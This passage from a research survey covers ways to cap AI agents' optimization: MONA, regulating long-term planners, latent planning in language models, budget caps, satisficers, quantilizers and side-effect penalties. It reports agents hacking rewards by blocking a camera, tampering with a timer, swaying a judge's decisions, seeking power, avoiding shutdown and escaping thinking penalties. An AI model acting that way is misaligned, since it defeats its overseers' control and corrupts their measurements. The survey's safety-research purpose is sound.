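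The third experiment varied the horizon. An agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. The agent could earn twice the reward by blocking the camera first and then pushing in two boxes. With perfect approval, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, while longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent cheated only at longer horizons. In practice, developers won't know how many steps a hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

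*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the published data from a neural-network version of this experiment. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of cases, while those trained with MONA never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a judge trained on examples. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails has few opportunities to cheat, so it's too early to tell whether MONA stays safe with a realistic overseer.

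MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they expect developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking.

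MONA doesn't address single-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns memorized answers. The approval also has to be based on what the overseer expects to happen, not on what actually happens. In an experiment where approval depended on the loan decisions that a frozen model made from each summary, the model in training learned to influence those decisions through its tone, and the hacking returned.

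Farquhar and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the idea that a shorter horizon always means weaker optimization. In it, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points, the most possible, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91 because an early reward leads it onto a path that turns out badly later.

### Regulating long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., *Science*, 2024) argues that governments should restrict long-term planning agents by law. It starts with an advanced AI system whose objective is to maximize its reward. If people might withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove their control if it gets the opportunity. The argument covers long-term planners in general, not only those produced by reinforcement learning. The planning horizon matters because resisting control may have only disadvantages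 at first and benefits much later, like the harmful plan in the timer example.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that testing would uncover this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They therefore propose banning developers from building such agents and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. CFG, a think tank, has recommended a similar ban until developers know how to make long-term planners understandable, transparent and fully controllable.

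The argument depends on assumptions beyond a long horizon. A profile of the lead author, Michael Cohen, by the AI safety organisation LawZero describes his earlier findings on long-term planners as "subject to several assumptions", and he mostly looks for agents that violate them. One possibility is an agent trained with MONA, which may carry out long plans but isn't rewarded in training for securing its own future rewards. A ban on every capable long-term planner could still cover such an agent.

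CFG also wants regulators to treat any model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as high-risk, but *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that training computation is a poor guide to the risk from agents that do much of their planning while they run. The paper proposes judging agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences are easier to observe than a planning horizon, but a short one can still do serious harm.

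The proposal in *Science* also considers how well an agent plans, as well as how far ahead. The agents that most concern Cohen and colleagues plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. The database agent that follows its first plan for months has a long horizon but may be no better at planning than an ordinary engineer. A regulator would need to measure both horizon and planning ability. Developers of language models don't set a planning horizon, so a regulator couldn't look it up.

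### Do language models plan ahead internally?

The planner in the rover experiment has a setting for how far ahead it plans. A language model writes one token at a time and has no such setting, so researchers have searched its activations for plans.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates the question with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that plans chooses the second line's rhyme first and builds the line towards it, while one that improvises writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. Earlier research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also cites evidence of look-ahead in a network that plays chess.

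*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model's representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. Predicting a future word from the model's activations doesn't prove that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future outputs are easy to predict even though it has nothing to plan.

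Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model needs some internal representation of "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers switched off the parts of the activations that represented the planned word, the models became less likely to write "an".

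This planning was limited when the models wrote rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the larger models' activations and got them to switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words did. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest model, but it increased with model size, so leading models may plan further ahead.

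Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured horizon and awareness of alternatives separately in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They trained small models and calculated how much information the activations from before the first word of an answer contained about the model's later choices. For text in an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. It stayed high when the task was to find a path through a network of points. On short paths, the activations contained more information about the second point along the way than the first, as if the model were working backwards from the goal.

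Each path problem had two correct routes and one false one. On short paths, the activations of models with standard training held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route they didn't take as about the false one. On longer paths the ratio was only 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. So the need to plan further ahead didn't make the other correct route stand out more in the activations. These measurements don't show whether the models use this information to compare routes.

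### Why a running agent's horizon is hard to measure

The experiments on internal planning cover a few tokens or points within one answer, while a safety cap would concern consequences days or years away. The training horizon doesn't reliably show how far ahead a model plans either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs, and that short-sighted training can produce an agent that acts over a long period. They also cite a 2020 objection by the researcher Richard Ngo that a model may learn to optimize while it runs, even if its training was short-sighted.

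An agent's behaviour is ambiguous about how far ahead it plans, too. If it makes a backup before editing a file, it may be anticipating a failure next week, or it may be repeating a habit common among programmers. Its written reasoning may not mention the plan. The planning horizon can also vary between tasks, and an instruction to consider next year's costs may extend it.

A developer could offer an agent a choice between a small reward now and a larger one after a delay, then lengthen the delay until the agent stopped waiting. But an agent might take the smaller reward because it didn't find the plan that leads to the larger one. In the timer example, a three-step agent that compares only 100 of the 1,000 plans misses the harmful one about 90% of the time. When it does, it behaves like the two-step agent.

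Showing the agent the complete plan would help to distinguish limited search from a short horizon. If the agent now chooses the delayed reward, limited search probably explains its earlier choice. If it still prefers the immediate one, its horizon may be short. The test should use harmless rewards, since an agent might reject a plan that involves tampering because it recognizes that people don't want it to tamper. Even then, an agent that plans far enough ahead could choose the immediate reward to avoid restrictions on what it does later.

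## Why does the same budget buy more from a stronger model?

An agent might have to compare a thousand plans to find a harmful one, but it may need only a few tries if training has made its model likely to propose that plan. This weakens any cap on tokens, candidates or steps, because the cap covers only the work the agent does during a run, not the much larger search that went into training the model.

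### How training stores past search

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is a clear example. It learns by playing against itself and repeats four steps.

1. A neural network suggests moves for the current position.
2. A tree search explores what could follow and settles on a move that is usually better than the network's own choice.
3. The program plays whole games this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves found by the search straight away.

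The next search then starts from better suggestions. A move that once took a long search to find can become the network's first choice.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on language models. The model writes several answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This resembles best-of-N, except that the model keeps what it learned from the high-scoring answers. If the scorer has a flaw, the model also retains ways to exploit it, which may partly explain why Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found higher exploit rates after reinforcement learning in all four pairs of models they compared.

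If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. The table shows that average for the two models in the timer example, along with the chance that at least one of ten patches includes tampering.

| | Base model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts to produce an honest speed-up | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| Average attempts to produce tampering | 1,000 | 10 |
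| Chance that ten patches include tampering | 1% | 65% |

With the base model, finding a patch that tampers takes about 10 bits of search. Training has already supplied 6.6 of those bits for the stronger model, which leaves about 3.4. A budget of ten patches will therefore often include one that tampers if the stronger model writes them, but rarely if the base model does.

Giving the stronger model a smaller budget helps only to a limited degree, because even a single patch from it, the smallest possible budget, tampers more often than the best of ten patches from the base model. The single patch is an honest speed-up 60% of the time and tampers 10% of the time, compared with 64% and 1% for the base model's best of ten.

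This happens because training in the example made tampering 100 times as likely but honest speed-ups only about six times as likely. If training had instead raised honest speed-ups to 60% and left tampering at 0.1%, the best of ten patches would be an honest speed-up 99% of the time and still tamper only 1% of the time. So a stronger model always gets more out of a budget, but whether it also does more harm depends on what its training rewarded.

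The formula 1/p can mislead when p is an average over tasks of differing difficulty. If an agent has a 50% chance of success per attempt on half of its tasks and a 0.1% chance on the rest, its average chance is about 25%, so the formula gives four attempts per task. The true average is 501, nearly all of it from the hard tasks. A stronger model may therefore save few attempts on easy tasks but very many on hard ones.

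### What board games showed

The cleanest measurements of this trade-off come from board games, and most are several years old. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which two players place tokens to connect opposite sides of a board. He saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and played them against one another. On the largest board, 9×9, he also varied the number of positions a player could examine before each move, from 1 to 512.

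With ten times as much training computation, a player could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. At that rate, a player that examines 450 positions per move would need only 30 after ten times as much training, and 2 after a hundred times as much. The trade-off ends at one position per move, where the player just follows its network and a cap on search can't restrain it any further.

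The result surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. His explanation is that a search during play has to improve only one decision, whereas training has to improve decisions across every position the player might face. Training therefore takes a lot of computation at the start, but every later game benefits from it.

Jones also found that a player with twice as much training computation as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the time. The same odds arise if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. In that toy model, more training amounts to having already made more attempts. Jones warned that the match might be a coincidence and that some of his findings might be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength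 grew with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but the fifteen-for-ten exchange rate comes only from Hex.

Chess programs show how much strength remains when search is switched off. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. The table gives their Elo ratings. A player rated 400 Elo above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many points in their games.

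| Program | Network suggests a move | Network rates positions | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search improved both programs by hundreds of points, and AlphaZero would have been at least 478 points weaker without it. But even without search, when it only rated positions, Leela's network came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with its full search.

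Ruoss and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of 15.3 billion possible moves, or about 24 years of computation. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It had not memorized its moves, since almost every new game soon reaches positions not in the training data.

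The network rates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so counting candidates gives about 30 per move and leaves out the 24 years of Stockfish computation used to train the network. The network copies Stockfish imperfectly, though. In the tournament, its rating was 412 Elo points below that of the Stockfish setting it learned from, which means Stockfish should take about 91% of the points in games between them.

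More recent networks need even less computation at each move, though the strongest programs still search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level by running once per move. The paper's own match was a 5–0 win against one person rated above 2100, well short of grandmaster strength, so that match alone is weak evidence for the description.

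These results carry over to language-model agents only in part. A board game has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, so a program can produce as much good training data as its developers have the compute for. Software and office work have none of these, so there's no reason to expect the same exchange rate. Winning is also the real goal in chess, so a network that learns more from search gets better at what its developers wanted, whereas a coding agent may learn exploits along with skills.

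Stored search is also specific to the tasks the model was trained on. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to play competition-level chess by reasoning in words. Models with a few million parameters, trained only on chess, could play far better than general models thousands of times larger. An agent's strength in one field is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with the same budget in another.

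### The same limits on today's agents

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about agents. It tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply false, outdated or conflicting information. In one task, a helper agent relies on old data to report that a new version of a service is working and urges sending live traffic to it, but the monitoring screens show it failing. The tested agent has to check the screens and restore the earlier settings. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, including cleanup such as releasing files it had locked. The reference solutions take 7 to 18 steps, about 10 on average, and most models were limited to 20.

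The table shows three of the models at their lowest and highest effort settings.

| Model and effort | Tasks passed | All tokens (millions) | Reasoning tokens per task | Cost | Hit the 20-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 23.5% | 364 | Under 50 | $1,848 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 25.2% | 511 | 600 | $2,631 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 13.8% | 345 | 400 | $708 | 0.3% |
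| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 20.8% | 497 | 2,800 | $1,031 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low | 13.5% | 349 | 3,900 | $547 | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 3.0% | 445 | 8,800 | $712 | 89.2% |

At low effort, the three models used nearly the same number of tokens, but Opus 5 passed about 70% more tasks than either of the others. Opus 5 at low effort also did about as well as Sonnet 5 at high effort, on 27% fewer tokens. It passed more tasks than Sonnet 5, but the 95% intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Opus 5 used about 2.6 million tokens per task passed, compared with 4 million for Sonnet 5.

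Most of these tokens are input. The software resends the growing conversation to the model at every step, so an agent that takes fewer steps uses much less input. The models differ even more in how many reasoning tokens they use. A cap of 1,000 reasoning tokens per task would not have affected a typical Opus 5 run at any effort level, while Gemini 3.5 Flash would have exceeded it several times over.

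Across the ten models for which Lai and colleagues had comparable reasoning-token counts, those that used more reasoning tokens at high effort tended to pass fewer tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But raising each model's effort from low to high significantly improved five of them, left four about the same and made only Gemini 3.5 Flash worse. A high token count can therefore mean that a model is running at higher effort than usual, or that it's a weaker model that needs more tokens to make progress. An overseer who compares different models by token count could easily mistake the least capable one for the strongest optimizer.

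Lai and colleagues then doubled the step limit for six models at high effort.

| Model | Passed with 20 steps | Passed with 40 steps | Hit the 20-step limit | Hit the 40-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
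| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |

The 20-step limit hardly affected Opus 5, and doubling it raised the model's score by less than two points. The same change more than quadrupled Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate, but that model still ran out of steps in 44% of its runs because it kept rereading files and repeating commands. A limit that noticeably restrained Opus 5 would have to be closer to ten steps, which would make the Gemini models nearly useless.

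Stronger models don't always use fewer steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the second-worst of the six models with 20 steps and the best with 40, and it reached 30.7% with 60. Lai and colleagues attribute this to how much it investigates before it changes anything. GPT-6 Astra, which had a 40-step limit from the start and passed 28.7% of the tasks, averaged 26 model calls per task, compared with 12 for Opus 5. A tight step limit may be most restrictive for capable agents that check the facts before acting, even though a safety cap should discourage that behaviour least.

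*CLASHarness* shows that a limit of 20 steps or 350 million tokens doesn't determine how much an agent achieves. It measures whether agents did the work people wanted, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do with the same limits.

### How fast a fixed budget loosens

A fixed spending cap allows more each time someone releases a cheaper model that is just as good. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. If the trend continued, 5 dollars would buy in a year what costs 65 dollars today.

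The rate of decline varies widely around the average. According to the summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but 7- to 10-fold on games. Costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only about 4.7-fold a year two years later. In one extreme case, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a difficult science exam in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

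These figures are prices, so they reflect cheaper chips and changes in what companies choose to charge, as well as better models. One reader of the summary pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investor subsidies may explain part of the fall. Another argued that the cost of finished work would fall more slowly, because it includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval. Both points are reasonable, and the second is a reason not to apply the 13-fold rate directly to long agent runs. Neither makes a spending cap much more effective, since an agent can do as much with a subsidized token as with any other.

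Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. After a year, such an attack would cost about $77 if its cost fell as quickly as the benchmark costs. A $100 spending cap that was far too small for the attack in November 2026 could then be enough.

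Better hardware can also loosen a cap on an agent's chip time, even if the model doesn't change. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, another Epoch AI analysis, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips run models faster than their raw speed suggests, so each unit of raw computing capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

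The number of agents, each with its own budget, is also likely to grow. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this on projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need. Delays in building data centres could slow this growth.

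### Adjusting the cap to the model

Developers could correct for this by recalibrating the cap for each new model. In Hex, they could use Jones's exchange rate and divide the search cap by 15 for each tenfold increase in training computation. No comparable rule exists for language-model agents, so developers would have to measure what each model achieves on a set of tasks under several caps.

With 20 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 7.5 percentage points fewer tasks than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but with 40 steps it had the highest score of any model on the benchmark. A developer who tested only the 20-step limit might conclude that the newer model was weaker and could safely have 40 steps. Its score rose 6 points from 20 to 30 steps and 10 points from 30 to 40, so a developer who extrapolated from the first two results would have underestimated the third.

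Testing with generous limits avoids that mistake but costs more. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that reasoning models keep improving as people spend more on running them, while the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. A test with a small budget will therefore miss abilities that ordinary users will soon be able to afford.

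A developer would also need separate calibrations for different kinds of work. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on its mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A single calibration for GPT-6 Astra would be too loose for mathematics or too tight for programming.

A regulator could avoid much of the testing by recalibrating on a schedule, for example by dividing every spending cap by 13 each year. But older models would then be unable to finish anything, and the caps would still be too loose wherever costs fell faster than average, as they do when models have only recently reached a level of performance.

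Developers could give each model whatever budget brings it to the same score, instead of adjusting an old cap. For example, they might allow each model just enough effort to pass 20% of the *CLASHarness* tasks. Opus 5 exceeded that at its lowest effort setting, so it would need some further restriction, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fell short even with 40 steps at high effort.

A general index could replace a single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Bogaart and colleagues describe an updated method that gives sounder ranges for each model's score and estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Epoch AI estimates a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so a rule that set a tighter cap for the more capable model would have about a 28% chance of applying it to the wrong one.

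Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal danger, either. In the timer example, ten patches from the base model and one from the stronger model are about equally useful, but the stronger model tampers ten times as often. To equalize the danger, a developer would have to measure how often each model finds exploits, including ones nobody has discovered yet.

The third approach is to keep the same cap for every model but weight each token by the model that produced it. Price is a convenient weight because it tends to be higher for stronger models. In the *CLASHarness* runs, Opus 5's tokens cost about two and a half times as much as Sonnet 5's on average. This outweighs Opus 5's advantage of needing fewer tokens per passed task, since Opus 5 at low effort cost $13.11 per passed task and Sonnet 5 at high effort cost $8.25. A spending cap would therefore restrain Opus 5 more than Sonnet 5, whereas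 a token cap would restrain Sonnet 5 more.

But price doesn't consistently follow ability. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 19.5% of the tasks at low effort for $59, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 12.0% at high effort for $578. Prices also change for commercial reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol that would have reduced the cost of its high-effort run from $2,165 to $1,725. At that rate, the same spending cap would have allowed about 25% more work from the same model.

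Weighting tokens by the computation each one takes would be more stable, but it would make a well-trained small model look weak. Token counts also depend on the form of a model's input. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 19.8% of the tasks using 70 million tokens, a seventh of Sonnet 5's total at high effort. It used fewer tokens partly because it read text transcripts where other models received images.

A weight based on ability would depend on which ability is measured. In the timer example, one patch from the stronger model is worth about six from the base model for honest speed-ups, but a hundred for tampering. If the cap is ten base-model patches, the stronger model is allowed one patch under the first weight and none under the second. Choosing the second weight requires knowing how often each model tampers.

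All three remedies therefore depend on measuring how capable the agent is. Tokens and steps were attractive as limits because software can count them without that measurement. Software can still enforce the limit during a run by counting, but the limit is only as reliable as the capability tests used to set it.

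## Can a cap be placed on the outcome itself?

A cap on outcomes limits what an agent brings about, however it gets there. A forbidden result is forbidden whether the agent used fifty reasoning tokens or fifty thousand, so a stronger model can't avoid the cap by being more efficient. Nor can an agent avoid it by using scripts or subagents, because their effects are part of the outcome. In the timer example, a cap of 5 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, with the base model as the default, forbids both models from tampering.

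The hard part is describing the forbidden results without listing them one by one. Some designs change how the agent chooses among its options, so that it settles for a good result or rarely picks the most extreme option. Others let it pursue its goal but penalize it for changing the rest of the world.

### Settling for a good enough result

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a threshold, even if it isn't the best one. As the pink car example showed, giving an agent a modest goal isn't enough to make it a satisficer. According to Arbital, if using more energy always makes success slightly more certain, the agent has a reason to use all the energy in the universe.

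A threshold on the chance of success removes that reason, but the agent can still choose an extreme plan that meets the threshold. If it ranks its plans, it can pick the top one as easily as a random one that qualifies. An agent that can rewrite itself could replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would very probably get the car painted.

Even a satisficer that chooses at random can favour keeping its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an example with three outcomes, two of which form a group. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, and the satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3. In two of the six ways to assign the points, both acceptable outcomes are in the group, so the agent always ends up there. In the other four, it ends up there half the time. It never favours the third outcome over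 the group. If staying switched on keeps more outcomes open than shutdown does, an easily satisfied agent may still tend to avoid shutdown.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models, but only to secondary criteria. Its method keeps those criteria above set thresholds while maximizing one main objective, which has no ceiling. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

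Aspiration-based agents have a target instead of a minimum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that meets targets for several criteria on average and keeps the remaining targets feasible as the agent acts. If the target for the pink car is a chance of exactly 0.95, a plan with a 0.9999 chance overshoots it, so the extra certainty has no value to the agent.

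Many policies can meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom to apply safety criteria. Suppose that in the timer example, changing nothing earns 0 points, an honest speed-up earns 1 and tampering earns 2, and the target is an average of 1. An agent can meet the target by always submitting honest speed-ups, or by tampering half the time and changing nothing the other half, so ruling out the tampering depends on the safety criteria.

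A limit on process can also produce a good-enough threshold. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) describes an imaginary machine that sells tickets printed with random numbers between 0 and 1. A player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the highest. If tickets are free, the player should keep buying forever. If each ticket costs c and the best so far is x, another ticket brings an average gain of (1 − x)²/2, so the player should stop once x reaches 1 − √(2c), which is 0.8 when c is 0.02. Similarly, an agent whose score is reduced by the computation it uses may do best by taking the first plan that is good enough, even though it is still maximizing its total score.

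An agent can evade a penalty on thinking by moving its thinking elsewhere. Kinniment hopes the penalty would partly prevent this, because an agent that stops searching early is less likely to find a way around it. But the chance of escape accumulates. If an agent has a 1% chance of escaping the penalty at each step, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 steps, and once it escapes, the penalty no longer restrains it. A cap on outcomes avoids this particular problem because outsourced thinking still has to produce a result, and the cap applies to that result.

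### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a more precise form of satisficing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the procedure.

1. Start from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by the agent's goal.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the distribution.
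4. Pick from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

At q = 1 the agent copies the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base policy might take. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times the base policy's expected harm. This holds whatever the harm is and however poorly the agent's goal reflects it. With q = 0.1, for example, the limit is ten times the base policy's expected harm. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that guarantees the same limit does better by the agent's own goal.

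Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit, so comparing it with a quantilizer in the timer example shows how much this optimality helps. Picking the best of ten base-model patches gives an honest speed-up 64% of the time and tampering 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 also tampers 1% of the time, but it gives an honest speed-up the other 99%. A developer can build one by drawing 100 patches and choosing at random among the ten with the best timer scores. Each patch then has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, which preserves the limit.

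With the stronger model as the base, the same quantilizer tampers every time. Of that model's patches, 10% tamper, and these get the best score, so they fill the whole top tenth.

| q | Base model: honest speed-up | Base model: tampering | Stronger model: honest speed-up | Stronger model: tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 14.1% | 0.14% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
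| 0.01 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The guarantee still holds for the stronger model, but it is useless there because the bound is ten times 10%, or 100%. A quantilizer caps outcomes only relative to its base policy, so a new base policy needs a new q. In this example, the best choice is the weaker model with strong selection, which works only because that model produces an honest speed-up one time in ten. Selection would not help on a task that the weaker model never completes.

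The guarantee also depends on how the proxy goal is wrong. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true performance as the proxy score plus whatever the proxy leaves out. The guarantees require demonstrations good enough that the omitted part isn't too bad on average. If the proxy can underrate an action by only a limited amount, quantilizing gives the best guaranteed performance. If the limit is instead on how much it can overrate an action, either pure imitation or pure optimization gives a better guarantee. If neither error is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

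Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. For instance, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the ordinary agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat simple imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. A small q also leaves few examples to learn from. The best 1% of the pinball task's 380 recorded games is about four games.

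MIRI notes that quantilizers are also weak in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose the base policy does enormous good and nearly as much harm. The quantilizer might multiply the harm by ten, with no guarantee that the good will also increase.

Quantilization addresses the objection that a mild agent might build a maximizer. If the base policy almost never builds one, the quantilizer will almost never do so either, even if that plan ranks highest under its goal. This protection is weaker if the base policy is a coding agent that routinely starts subagents.

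### What happens over many choices

A quantilizer's limit applies to each choice, and agents make many choices. The plan to tamper with the timer needs three steps. If the base model takes each step 10% of the time, independently, it completes the plan once in a thousand runs. An agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 may take all three every time, which makes the plan a thousand times as likely.

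If each step caused its own share of the harm, the tenfold limit would still hold for the total. The limit fails when harm comes from a combination of steps that are harmless on their own. With n steps, it can then grow to (1/q)ⁿ.

Ranking whole runs instead of single steps restores the tenfold limit. A developer could have the agent complete a job 100 times in separate copies of the files, then choose at random among the ten best results. This takes 100 times as much computation, and it is impossible when a run sends emails or moves money. It also allows very little selection per step in a long job, since choosing from the best tenth provides 3.3 bits of selection, or 0.033 bits per step over 100 steps.

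### Charging for side effects

Impact measures keep the agent's goal unchanged but penalize the agent for changing anything else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses the idea and notes that it is difficult to choose a baseline, the state of the world from which to count changes.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use agents on small grids to show problems with the obvious baselines for a side-effect penalty. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop any change, including changes that other people want. In one test, it took sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a hungry customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. In another test, it earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the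 end of a belt, then put the vase back to break because it would have broken without the agent.

Their preferred baseline asks at every step what would have happened if the agent had done nothing just then. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states of the world:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R measures how easily the agent can reach state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred because more states become unreachable. With this penalty and the step-by-step baseline, the agent avoided all the bad behaviours that Krakovna and colleagues tested.

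Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline, though. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. A driving agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Computing the exact penalty also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals, rather than changes in its access to states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave an agent a set of random side goals. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each side goal after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total it could achieve after doing nothing. Suppose a coding agent could earn 10 points on each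 of three side goals after doing nothing, but 7, 10 and 12 points after an action that deletes a folder and grants it new permissions. The penalty is (3 + 0 + 2)/30, or about 0.17, multiplied by a strength setting λ.

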